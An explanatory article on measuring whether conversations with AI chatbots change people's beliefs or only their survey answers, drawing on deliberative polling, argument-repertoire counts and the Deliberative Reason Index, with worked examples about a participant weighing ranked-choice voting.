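# Measuring whether conversations with AI change what people believe or only how they phrase it

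## What is the difference between a changed belief and changed wording?

Researchers who study how AI persuades people mostly rely on surveys. They ask people for their view on an issue, have them talk with a chatbot, ask again, and treat the difference as the effect of the conversation. But a reported opinion, meaning the answer someone gives to a survey question, may not match what that person believes. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s over what these answers measure, because many people answer the same question differently from one year to the next. A person can also change the words or arguments they use without changing the view behind them, which is called a wording change.

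Suppose researchers ask a participant, Ruth, how strongly she supports ranked-choice voting on a scale from 0 to 100, and she answers 40. (Under ranked-choice voting, people rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials drop the last-placed candidate and pass those ballots to each voter's next choice, repeating this until somebody has a majority.) After talking with a chatbot for ten minutes, Ruth answers 60. When the researchers ask why, she writes that ranked-choice voting "stops votes being wasted", repeating the chatbot almost word for word.

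At least five things could have happened:

1. Reasons persuaded her. She now sees that a vote for a minor candidate does nothing to decide between the two front-runners, that a ranked ballot would pass to her second choice, and that this is worth having.
2. She deferred. Deference means adopting a view because one trusts the source, without grasping the reasons for it. The chatbot seemed to know about elections, and that was enough.
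3. She made a narrow concession: she gave up one reason for her belief and kept the belief. She used to object that ranking gives some people two votes, and the chatbot's answer disposed of that. She would still vote to keep the present system, for other reasons, but the slider is the only place where she can admit to having lost an argument.
4. She answered to please. Researchers call this a demand effect, a change in answers that comes from guessing what they want.
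5. She gained better words. She had half liked the idea all along and marked 40 because she could not have defended anything higher. Now she has a sentence to defend it with.

The 20-point move and the borrowed phrase are consistent with all five explanations, since people often repeat an argument in the words they first encountered, whether or not they understood it. A bigger move would not help tell the explanations apart, because Ruth could go from 40 to 90 out of trust or politeness. More than one explanation can also apply at once. For example, she might understand half the argument and take the rest on trust.

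### Belief, attitude and answer

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude we have when we take something to be true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). Ruth can believe that ranked-choice voting stops votes being wasted, and that claim is true or false. Her support for the system is an evaluation rather than a belief. *Attitudes and Attitude Change* (Albarracin and Shavitt, 2018) defines an attitude as a person's evaluation of something, from favorable to unfavorable, and counts a move from one category to another, such as from disfavor to favor, as attitude change. If 50 is neutral, Ruth's move from 40 to 60 crosses that line, while an equally large move from 65 to 85 would not.

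In everyday speech, changing someone's mind can mean changing a belief or an attitude, and both are hard to measure because the researcher sees only the answer. People also use answers for more than reporting what they think. *How We Do Things with Surveys*, a 2025 paper that treats surveys as a stylized kind of conversation, describes a nonvoter who claims to have voted in order to convey that they are the kind of person who does their civic duty. Ruth might likewise have answered 60 to convey that she is open to argument.

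### Why answers move without a chatbot

*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) reported on a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions over four years, usually at two-year intervals. Only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side of an issue twice running, when ten in twenty would have done so by chance. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power, the answers almost perfectly fitted a model in which some people held a fixed view and everyone else answered as though flipping a coin. Other questions fitted less well, and Converse allowed for a small group who really did change their minds. Still, he concluded that large parts of the electorate "do not have meaningful beliefs" even on issues that politicians fight over. He later called such answers "non-attitudes", according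 to the biographical article *Philip Converse*. If Ruth's answers are of this kind, neither her 40 nor her 60 reflects a belief.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) accepted the instability but explained it differently. They argued that most people hold a mix of "considerations", reasons for favoring one side of an issue or the other, and that the mix is rarely consistent. A question brings some of these to mind, especially those the person has thought about recently, and the answer is roughly their average. One teacher in their data emphatically wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Both answers came from real concerns. Question order can also shift answers across a whole sample. In a Cold War experiment they cite, 37% of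 Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% said so when interviewers had first asked about American reporters in Russia.

This view should be taken seriously because it challenges the distinction between a changed belief and changed wording. If Zaller and Feldman are right, Ruth probably has no single level of support for a survey to measure. Suppose, for example, that she worries about complicated ballots and dislikes wasted votes, and the chatbot has just spent ten minutes on wasted votes. Her earlier answer of 40 and her new answer of 60 are then both sincere. Even the claim that she only gained better words becomes unclear, since a phrase that brings a reason to mind more easily will change her answers for as long as it has that effect.

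The distinction still partly holds, though, because Zaller and Feldman describe attitude change as an adjustment in the mix of considerations, as distinct from a temporary change in which ones come to mind. The chatbot may have given Ruth a new reason, changed how she weighs an old one, or only reminded her of it for an afternoon. The extra thinking also doesn't guarantee that her second answer is truer. Zaller and Feldman expected that making people stop and think would make their responses more stable, but could not confirm it.

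Other political scientists blame the questions more than the people. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, attributed much of the apparent incoherence to measurement error in single survey items, which shrinks when researchers average many questions on one subject. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, accepted that correcting for this error makes people's attitudes look considerably more stable and coherent, but objected that some statistical corrections treat real ambivalence as noise. He added that what people mean by their survey answers was still far from settled. Both accounts imply that one person's two answers to one question, as in Ruth's case, are weak evidence of anything.

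### What an experiment can settle

In a before-and-after design, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after a conversation. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a typical example. Participants rated their belief in a conspiracy theory on a 0–100 slider before talking with an AI, right afterwards, and again after the researchers debriefed them. In one of the studies, they also wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it, so that the researchers could compare what people would say in public with what they marked on the slider.

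Comparing people's positions before and after a conversation isn't enough to show the AI's effect, because people change position for many reasons and in all directions. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases. In another 19.3%, they moved away from the AI's stance, sometimes abandoning a view it had just supported. Some of those who moved towards the AI may have been just as likely to change position anyway, and happened to move in its direction.

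Researchers deal with this by adding a control group: randomly chosen participants who do not get the conversation under study, and who often talk with the AI about something unrelated, such as gardening. Random assignment means that chance alone decides who goes into which group. With enough people, the groups will then be much alike at the start, even in ways that nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them beyond what chance would produce must come from the conversation. Suppose support for ranked-choice voting rises by 9 percentage points on average among people who discussed it and by 3 among those who discussed gardening. The effect of the conversation is 6 points. (A percentage point is one unit on a 0–100 scale, or a difference of one in a percentage.)

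To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often express an effect in standard deviations. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer falls from the average. If it were 25 points for Ruth's question, a 5-point effect would be 0.2 standard deviations. Albarracin and Shavitt put the usual effect of a message or program on attitudes at about 0.22, which they call small, and which would be five or six points here. An average shift of 20 points would be very large by that standard, although it is unremarkable for one person to shift that much.

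A control group therefore rules out a sixth explanation, that the numbers would have risen anyway, but only for the group as a whole. It does not rule out the other five, because each of them is an effect of the conversation on Ruth.

### Signs of a changed belief

Researchers need more than the number to choose among the five. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists dispositions that philosophers have associated with believing something: agreeing when somebody states it, being surprised to find it false, accepting what follows from it, and relying on it when making plans. Survey researchers can look for similar signs.

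One sign of a changed belief is that the change lasts. If Ruth is back at 40 a month later, the chat probably did little more than draw her attention to one reason. But people can give consistent answers without holding a view. Someone who chooses between two options by flipping a coin will give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, and someone can keep repeating a slogan without believing it. A person's answers can also vary while their concerns stay the same, as happened with the teacher.

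A real change should also spread to related questions. Ruth should become more favorable to ranked ballots in party primaries, and perhaps to other schemes that help small parties. But this evidence can mislead in both directions. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe a family of theories on which people store beliefs in separate fragments, so that one belief can change while logically related ones stay the same. Opinions can also spread without understanding. Converse distinguished knowing "what goes with what" from knowing why, and people can learn from a party or a chatbot that certain opinions belong together without seeing the connection.

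Researchers can also score how well a person explains her view by counting and grading the reasons she gives. An explanation shows that she understands an argument, but not that she believes it, since a competent debater can explain a case she rejects. Failing to explain a view is also weak evidence that she doesn't hold it. Zaller came to think that his 1992 theory had neglected opinions that matter a good deal in politics but that people may be unable to put into words for an interviewer.

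Suppose somebody then tells Ruth that votes can still go to waste, because a ballot doesn't count in the last round if all the candidates on it have been eliminated. If she stays at 60, that looks like conviction, but it could also be stubbornness or a failure to understand the point. If she gives way, her earlier change may still have been real, and she may have changed her mind again because the new argument was good. The review *Attitude Strength* (2023) cites research suggesting that some persuasive techniques may work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones, although psychologists used to assume the reverse for almost all techniques.

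The last sign, action, seems the most convincing. For example, Ruth might sign a petition or vote for ranked ballots in a referendum. Such evidence is valuable because, as Zaller argues from work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, partisans adopt their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when they vote. However, people also sign petitions because a friend asks them to, and they keep quiet about beliefs that could get them into trouble. Sometimes there may be no clear answer about what someone believes. Schwitzgebel argues in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that a person who sincerely asserts one thing but is disposed to act quite differently is in between believing it and not believing it.

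No single sign is decisive, but the explanations predict different combinations of signs. An answer meant to please should fade when a different team asks without a chatbot present. A narrow concession should show up when Ruth discusses the objection she dropped, but not in the referendum. Deference is harder to identify, because someone who defers can pass nearly every test except explaining the view.

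### Two separate questions

A view taken on trust may be a real belief. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe how a person could adopt a belief because of what an AI produced, reason from it or act on it, and continue to be guided by it in later thought and action. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. Deference can also be reasonable. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) compares it with relying on a calculator, which is legitimate as long as the user understands well enough what the calculator can and cannot do.

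So whether Ruth's view changed is one question, and whether she can reason with the argument or only repeat it is another.

| | She can reason with the argument | She can only repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Her view changed** | Reasons persuaded her | She deferred |
| **Her view did not change** | She conceded one point, or found better words for an old view | She borrowed a line, perhaps to please |

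These categories are not cleanly separate, since people who answer to please may also understand the argument. Asking people which category they are in helps only a little. In the experiments in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants could say whether their peers' ratings or their peers' stated reasons had changed their minds. This is close to the distinction between deference and persuasion, and people with an AI bot among their peers chose both options more often than the control group did. But these are self-reports, and Guingrich and colleagues point out that someone can get a belief from an AI and still feel that she arrived at it by herself.

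## How do deliberative polls measure considered opinion?

Ruth heard ten minutes of argument, mostly for one side. Political scientists have also studied what happens when people hear both sides over several days. Their main tool is the deliberative poll. They survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced material to read, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. This is meant to measure considered opinion, an opinion held after learning about an issue and weighing reasons on more than one side.

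The political scientist James Fishkin came up with deliberative polling in 1988, according to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*. He and his colleague Robert Luskin saw it as a way to fix ordinary polling. In the 1930s the pollster George Gallup had hoped that newspapers, radio and opinion polls would together create a national town meeting, as Fishkin and Luskin (2005) recount in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*. Citizens would hear the arguments, and polls would measure what they concluded. In practice, many poll respondents have hardly heard the arguments and give the unstable answers that Converse described.

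An ordinary poll measures what people think now, however little they have thought about the issue. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002), in *Considered Opinions*, say that a deliberative poll shows what the public would think "if it thought more earnestly and had more information". They claim only that people leave a weekend of discussion somewhat closer to being ideal citizens than when they arrived, so they suggest that which way opinion moves may matter more than where it ends up.

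### From the first questionnaire to the last

A typical poll runs as follows:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of the population and ask everyone in it about the issue, before showing them any material.
2. They invite people from the sample to an event, usually over a weekend, and pay their expenses. For the first British poll they interviewed 869 people, of whom 301 came.
3. They give participants a briefing that sets out the main proposals with arguments for and against each. In later polls, a committee of people with opposing views checks it for balance.
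4. At the event, they assign participants at random to small groups. Trained moderators bring out the competing arguments and keep their own views to themselves. The groups don't vote or try to agree.
5. Each group writes questions and puts them to panels of experts or politicians who disagree with one another.
6. Participants privately fill in the original questionnaire again.

Better-designed deliberative polls add a control group that doesn't attend the event and a follow-up survey some months later. These control groups are usually weaker than those in a laboratory experiment. Researchers can choose at random whom to invite, but they can't make anyone attend for a weekend, and people who accept may differ from people who would have refused.

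### Scoring what people know

Participants could sit through the whole process and learn nothing, so researchers put factual questions in both questionnaires and combine the answers into a score called a knowledge index.

If the questions are multiple choice, some right answers will be lucky guesses. A standard correction subtracts an estimate of the luck:

score = right answers − wrong answers ÷ (number of options − 1)

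Each right answer adds a point, each wrong answer subtracts a third of a point, and "don't know" scores zero. Someone who guesses blindly among four options will, on average, be wrong three times for every time she is right, so three wrong answers suggest one lucky right answer. Suppose Ruth takes a test of ten four-option questions about voting systems before and after the event. Before it, she gets 3 right and 6 wrong and answers "don't know" to one, so her score is 3 − 6/3 = 1. Afterwards, she gets 6 right and 3 wrong, again with one "don't know", and scores 6 − 3/3 = 5. She has gained 4 points, although she has only 3 more right answers. Someone who guessed blindly on all ten questions would average 2.5 right and 7.5 wrong, for a score of zero.

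The formula treats every wrong answer as a failed guess, so it unfairly takes a third of a point from someone who was confidently mistaken and didn't guess. The British poll used true-or-false items, for which the corrected score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. Luskin and colleagues tried the correction, found that it made very little difference, and reported uncorrected scores.

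A more serious problem is that these tests are short and cover only facts. The British one had eight items, and the researchers dropped one because it amounted to a trick question. Participants could learn from the briefing that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe. One might take this as a reason to imprison fewer people, another as proof that Britain had many criminals, and a third might never think about it again. All three would get the item right. The researchers acknowledged that they had no measure of new perspectives or harder thinking, which are at least as much a part of considering an issue as learning facts is.

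### How far opinions move

The British poll, held in Manchester in April 1994, was about crime. On 35 of 52 opinion items, the average answer changed by more than chance could plausibly explain. On a five-point scale, average support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, while support for the right to silence under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. Participants remained as supportive as before of making prison life tougher and of the death penalty for some crimes.

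On the death penalty, the average answer barely moved, from 3.80 to 3.79, yet 42% of participants gave a different answer the second time. Luskin and colleagues count such individual changes as a success too, because deliberation could push people in opposite directions. But these changes are weak evidence that deliberation had an effect, because the poll had no control group and many people's answers vary randomly anyway. Shifts in the average are more convincing because random changes mostly cancel out.

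Participants learned about the legal system. Their average score on four questions about it rose from 53% to 71%. The share who knew that Britain had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%. Their scores on general politics stayed at about 50%. This is reassuring, because people who had only got better at taking the test should have improved on both.

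Denmark held a national deliberative poll in August 2000, ahead of its referendum on adopting the euro. The organisers brought together 364 citizens for a weekend and questioned them before, during and after it (Andersen and Hansen, 2002, *Deliberativt demokrati og den nationale folkehøring om euroen*). In *How deliberation makes better citizens*, Hansen and Normann Andersen (2007) report considerable changes in political opinion. They also found that participants knew more and had become better at forming reasoned opinions. That ability is closer to the meaning of "considered" than a factual score is. The researchers saw self-interest and domination in the discussions as well as mutual understanding.

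The best-known recent example is America in One Room. In September 2019, organisers brought 526 registered voters to Dallas to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy over a long weekend, and 523 of them completed it. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions at home. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) focuses on 26 of the 47 policy proposals that people rated from 0 to 10. These 26 sharply divided the parties at the start. On each, at least 15% of Democrats were at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans were at the other, and most of each party was on the same side as its strongest partisans.

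Some of the shifts were enormous for a single weekend:

| Proposal | Group | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of refugees resettled in the US | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
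| Give every newborn a government bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The average positions of the two parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. The control group changed very little, so news events can't explain much of this. Among people who started at 0 or 10, the ends of the scale, the parties converged on all 26. The scale itself explains part of this, because these people could only stay put or move inwards. But the convergence was still significant on all 26 when the researchers compared it with the control group.

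Deliberation can evidently change reported opinions, and in more than one political direction, but the new opinions aren't necessarily considered. Participants might have been swayed by fellow participants they liked, or by what they thought the organisers hoped to hear.

### Did learning cause the change?

The inventors of the method respond that if opinions changed because people learned, the changes are more than noise or conformity. In that case, the people who learned most should have changed their opinions most, and in the same direction as the sample as a whole.

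Luskin and colleagues tested the prediction on the Manchester data. They combined the opinion items into five scales, on punishment, policing, suspects' rights, self-protection and the social causes of crime. On every scale except social causes, where knowledge made no difference, people with higher knowledge scores at the end had moved further in the direction that participants moved overall. Under their model, a participant who began at her group's average on punishment would become about 1 point less punitive on a 100-point scale if she answered none of the seven knowledge questions correctly at the end, and about 9 points less punitive if she answered them all correctly.

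The researchers measured learning by people's final test scores rather than their gains, which weakens the evidence that those who learned most changed most. They chose final scores because somebody who begins with seven right answers out of seven can't show any gain, although she may learn more over the weekend than a beginner, since people who know a subject tend to pick up new information about it more easily. But a final score also reflects what people knew before they arrived, and the researchers got essentially the same results when they used starting scores instead. The data therefore fit equally well the claim that those who already knew most changed most. The researchers acknowledged this in a footnote, where they called this second finding "less satisfying" to show. Education did not predict who changed, which counts against the simplest alternative, that the results just reflect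 schooling.

Europolis, a deliberative poll held in 2009, brought 348 people from across the European Union to Brussels to discuss immigration and climate change. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) compared them with a control group of 729. Between April and August, participants' average favorability to immigration rose from 5.47 to 5.79 on a 0–10 scale, while the control group's went from 5.08 to 5.10. Participants also became more pro-environment and more positive about the EU. Their knowledge increased, while the control group's barely changed.

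Yet gains in knowledge did not significantly predict change in any of the eight attitudes Sanders checked. He then tried final knowledge scores, which had predicted change in Manchester. Only one of the eight results was significant, and it was in the wrong direction, with people who knew more at the end attaching less importance to immigration. He also tested the quality of group discussion, pressure to conform to the group, and how useful participants had found the experts, politicians, documents and informal chats. Hardly any of these factors predicted change more often than would be expected by chance.

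Sanders's result doesn't show that learning had no effect. His quiz had only six items, so his measure of learning was rough. He also looked for an effect of knowledge in the same direction for everyone, but he notes that Zaller's work would suggest it might make some people more liberal and others less so. He measured opinions two months after the event, when some of the effect may have faded. Still, if learning were the main cause of opinion change in these polls, one would expect clearer evidence of it than he found.

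In *A Different Take on the Deliberative Poll*, Sturgis, Roberts and Allum (2005) looked instead at attitude constraint, the degree to which a person's opinions on related questions fit together. Their evidence linking constraint to information was also mixed.

The link between learning and opinion change seems plausible but poorly established. A rise in test scores is useful mainly as a check. If people's opinions change a lot but they have learned nothing, we should doubt that they considered the issue. If they have learned something, they may still have changed their minds for other reasons.

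### A bundled treatment, and other people in the room

A deliberative poll exposes people to many influences at once. Participants know for weeks that they will have to discuss the subject, perhaps on television, so they start paying attention to the news. Then they read the briefing, talk in groups, question experts and carry on arguing in the bar. When opinions shift, nobody can say which of these caused the change. Luskin and colleagues conceded this, describing the whole event as "one grand, undifferentiated experimental treatment". They replied that it is enough for the poll to show that attitudes changed along with knowledge and thought, however this came about.

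That reply works for advising a government, but it is less helpful for explaining why people changed their answers. Fishkin and colleagues also cite earlier experiments that did separate the parts, in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. This supports bringing people together to talk, but it also weakens the case for relying on a knowledge test. If information alone has so little effect, a knowledge test will miss much of what changes people's opinions.

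People who discuss an issue in a group may conform to one another. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that groups tend to move towards a more extreme version of what most members already think, because members hear a lopsided set of arguments and compare themselves with one another. Luskin and colleagues tested for this in Manchester, using 20 groups and five opinion scales, for 100 cases in all. If groups were shifting their members' views in this way, most groups should have moved further from the overall average, and their members should have become more alike. The first happened in 51 cases and the second in 53. In a fuller analysis, belonging to the group with the highest starting average rather than the lowest shifted a participant by about 4 points out of 100. The group therefore had a small influence, and part of it may have been legitimate persuasion.

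The design is also meant to reduce the pressure. Participants never have to announce a final position, and they answer the last questionnaire confidentially. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

Confidentiality protects people from their neighbours' disapproval, but it does less to limit the influence of the organisers, who wrote the questionnaire and will read the answers. Sanders suspected that the organisers might affect the results, because the academics who run these events tend to have liberal views, and their outlook may pervade the weekend however hard they try to be neutral. This would be a demand effect spread over the whole event, so comparing one small group with another would not reveal it. As a possible sign of it, he pointed out that Europolis participants had warmed to the EU itself, which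 was not one of the two discussion topics, though spending three pleasant days with people from all over Europe could also have caused this. He proposed running otherwise identical events with a different ethos to see whether the results changed, a test that seems to merit more attention than it has had.

Other evidence only partly addresses the concern that speakers or organisers swayed participants. Eight polls on energy policy in Texas and neighbouring states produced broadly the same results, despite having different participants and discussions and only some overlap in experts. A few persuasive speakers are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but the organisers could still have influenced them, since the events shared a format and a research team. In Dallas, opinion moved right on economics and left on the other four subjects. This is evidence against the view that participants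 simply followed the organisers' politics, although a preference for moderation could produce some of the same shifts.

### What remained a year later

Researchers surveyed the Dallas participants and the control group again in July 2020, ten months after the event, and around the presidential election that November. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The scores moved significantly over the weekend but had largely moved back by July. After the researchers adjusted for changes in the control group, the lasting effect seemed to disappear.

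Fishkin and colleagues do not think this undermines the method, because the poll is meant to record what people conclude while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards people forget, return to their usual news and friends, and hear new arguments that may be one-sided. This is a reasonable defence of using the poll to advise policymakers. But a lasting change is one of the more useful signs that people changed their beliefs and not just their answers, and that sign is missing here. The follow-up survey can't show whether people formed considered opinions and then lost them during a bitter campaign, or whether, as Zaller and Feldman's account would suggest, the weekend only brought certain reasons to mind for a while.

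Other differences lasted. In July, participants were more likely than the control group to think their political opinions were worth listening to, and more of them knew which party held the House and which the Senate. Their scores on those questions had not risen by the end of the weekend, so they seem to have learned the answers on their own in the months that followed. Fishkin and colleagues call this a civic awakening.

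The researchers also found a large gap in voting intention in October 2020, when Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by only 3.8 points in the control group. They found no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups over the year. Nor did they find that participants had taken a more negative view of the government's response to the pandemic, after accounting for their initial policy views.

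The weekend apparently changed votes even though it left policy opinions roughly where they had been, which is hard to interpret. The researchers attributed part of the effect to people who had moved left during the event. They estimated that this shift raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points, or 6 among those with centrist or slightly left-leaning views. The gap between the groups was much larger. If it came mostly from people choosing Biden over Trump, it amounts to about 12 points of Biden's vote share, and most of it remains unexplained.

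## What do the reasons people give show about their opinions?

A knowledge test can show that Ruth has learned how officials count ranked ballots, but not whether this knowledge affects her opinion of the system. To find out, researchers can ask for her reasons. They can count them, grade how well she connects them, or check whether people who give different reasons also want different things done.

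### Counting reasons on both sides

The simplest measure is argument repertoire, the number of relevant reasons a person can give for their own opinion and for the opposing one. Cappella, Price and Nir (2002) introduced it in *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality* and used it to study online political discussion during the 2000 US presidential campaign.

The Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Argument repertoire* describes a procedure in which people first rated how favorable they were to each of the two main parties on a four-point scale. They then explained, in answers to two open questions about each party, why they felt as they did and why other people might feel the opposite. Every relevant reason earned one point, whichever side it supported.

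Coders counted a reason as relevant if people acknowledge it as plausible in public debate. Someone who supported the Republicans because he knew some Republicans received no point for that reason. Coders did not check whether a reason was accurate. A person who favored the Republicans "because the party's policies favored the poor over the rich" still received a point, since he might believe that making the wealthy richer eventually helps the poor. The researchers left factual accuracy to be measured by ordinary knowledge questions.

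Cappella and colleagues based their measure on the work of Deanna Kuhn, who set a higher standard. At Kuhn's top level, people offer several explanations with genuine evidence for them, raise counterarguments to their own view, and explain why they still hold it. Cappella and colleagues didn't require evidence because people rarely offer any. Kuhn had to ask a series of questions in face-to-face interviews to get even a little, which is impractical in a large survey.

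Counting reasons also requires judgment. If Ruth writes that ranked-choice voting "stops votes being wasted, so small parties get a fair chance", one coder may count one reason and another two. Researchers therefore write a rulebook, train the coders and check how well they agree, as Stromer-Galley (2007) did in *Measuring Deliberation's Content* when coding discussions about Pittsburgh's schools. A simple percentage can make agreement look better than it is, because some matches happen by chance. Suppose two coders judge the same 100 reasons and each calls 80 of them relevant. If they picked their 80 at random, they would still agree on about 68 of the 100, so agreement on 84 is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

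Cappella and colleagues found that their measure was reliable and also checked that it measured the right thing. People with higher scores knew more about politics, were more interested in it, talked about it more and followed the news more closely. They were also better educated, older and more committed to their party. During the campaign they were more likely to attend the online discussions and to speak up in them.

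This is good evidence that the count reflects political engagement. It is weaker evidence of considered opinion, because someone who just enjoys arguing would also follow politics, attend discussions and list many reasons. People who took part in the discussions tended to score higher on particular issues their groups had covered, which suggests that they picked up arguments there. But higher scorers were also more likely to attend in the first place, so the discussions may not explain the whole difference.

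The reasons a person can give for the opposing view are probably the more informative half of the score, since people can learn the case for their own side from friends who agree with them. In *Does Disagreement Contribute to More Deliberative Opinion?*, Price, Cappella and Nir (2002) surveyed 1,684 Americans in February and March 2000, asking how often they talked about politics and how much disagreement they encountered. People who encountered more disagreement could give more reasons, particularly reasons why others might disagree with them. The researchers concluded that disagreement contributes to this ability. That is plausible, but a single survey can't rule out that people who already understand the other side tolerate disagreement better and so avoid it less.

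### Scoring Ruth before and after

Before her chat, Ruth rates ranked-choice voting at 40, so she is mildly opposed. She gives two reasons: the ballot is complicated, and ranking gives some people two votes. When the researchers ask why others might support it, she says it would help small parties. She scores 2 for her own side and 1 for the other.

After the chat she is at 60, mildly in favor. In one outcome, she has added a single reason, that ranked-choice voting stops votes being wasted, and she can still give her two old objections. In another, the conversation also covered the case against, and she has added a third objection, that a ballot drops out of the count once every candidate on it has lost.

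| | Reasons for | Reasons against | Own side | Other side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before (40) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After, new reason for her new side only (60) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After, new reasons on both sides (60) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The middle row is misleading. Ruth has learned one argument for the side she now supports, but her own-side score hasn't changed and her other-side score has risen, as though she had come to understand her opponents better. This happens because she switched sides, so her old objections now count as reasons for the other side. If she had heard the same argument and stayed at 40, that argument would have counted as a reason for the other side. Persuasion researchers can avoid the problem by counting reasons for and against the proposal, whatever the person's own position.

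The last row looks most like a considered opinion, since Ruth now knows more of the case on both sides. But the total doesn't always rise when somebody thinks harder. If the chatbot had also convinced Ruth that nobody gets two votes, she would have dropped that objection. In the first outcome, she would then have two reasons for and one against. Her total would be 3, the same as when she started, because argument repertoire doesn't add anything for discarding a bad reason.

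Counting reasons also gives Ruth the same point for "stops votes being wasted" whether she understood the argument or copied it, so a chatbot that supplies arguments can inflate the count.

### Do people's reasons fit their preferences?

Ruth could list five reasons that have nothing to do with her preference. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) addresses this by measuring how well reasons and preferences fit together across a group. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) assume that if a group shares an understanding of an issue, how much two members differ in their views of it should roughly match how much they differ in what they want.

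Participants place 20 to 40 statements from public debate on a scale from "most agree" to "most disagree", without having to write anything. These statements are the considerations, which include values and beliefs as well as reasons. Participants then rank a short list of policies, which gives their preferences. One Australian citizens' jury discussed a rough track through the Daintree rainforest. The statements included "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas such as the Daintree", and the policy options ranged from paving the track with bitumen to closing it.

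The researchers then take every possible pair of participants and calculate two correlations, one for the statements and one for the policies. A correlation of 1 means that the two people put everything in the same order, −1 means that they put it in opposite orders, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The gap between the two correlations shows how badly the pair's reasons and preferences fit. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives a formula that amounts to this:

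DRI = 1 − 2 × the average, over all pairs, of |agreement on considerations − agreement on preferences|

The vertical bars make the gap positive whichever correlation is larger. A perfect fit gives 1. Flechtner gives the lowest possible score as −1, although the formula goes lower if the average gap exceeds 1. Most real groups score between 0 and 1.

Suppose Ruth discusses voting systems with two other people, Omar and Lena, and they rank four options:

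| | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked-choice voting | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Two-round runoff | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Proportional representation | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Present system | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Ruth and Omar's rankings correlate at 0.8, Ruth and Lena's at −0.4, and Omar and Lena's at −0.2. Before the discussion, all three give fairly similar responses to the statements, so the responses don't explain why Lena wants to keep the present system. During the discussion, Lena realises that she cares much more than the others about a quick and simple count. She changes her responses to the statements, but nobody changes their ranking.

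| Pair | Agreement on preferences | Agreement on considerations, before | Gap | Agreement on considerations, after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Omar | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ruth and Lena | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Omar and Lena | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The average gap falls from 0.5 to about 0.13, so the DRI rises from 0 to 0.73. The group is no closer to agreeing on a voting system, and its members agree less about the considerations than before. But their disagreement now makes sense, because how much they disagree about voting systems more closely matches how much they disagree about the considerations. Political scientists call this kind of shared understanding "meta-consensus".

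The example also shows why the index describes a group rather than an individual. Researchers can calculate a score for one person by averaging only the pairs that include her. Ruth's score rises from 0.1 to 0.7 because Lena changed her answers, although Ruth changed none of her own. *Deliberative reason index* (Niemeyer and Veri, 2022) therefore describes what the index measures as an "emergent group-level property". A researcher could compare the DRI of a control group with that of a hundred people who had talked with a chatbot, but this would not show whether Ruth in particular had changed her mind.

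### Results from nineteen forums

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the DRI to 19 forums, all in Western countries. Seventeen consisted of ordinary citizens and two of people with a stake in the issue. The DRI rose in 16 of the 19, and they estimated the average effect of taking part at 0.113, which they consider substantial.

The Daintree jury improved far more, from −0.07 to 0.49. Its 12 members initially agreed on many considerations but disagreed about the road. The researchers blame misleading claims from the public campaigns on both sides for dividing people who had much in common.

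In a Swedish study, Uppsala Speaks, the DRI improved substantially in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only filled in the surveys. This is evidence that answering the same questions twice isn't enough to raise the score. The deliberating group that did more to prepare for working together, including mindfulness exercises, improved more than the other. Across all the forums, such "group building" had a larger effect than any other feature the researchers examined. Longer forums did no better than short ones.

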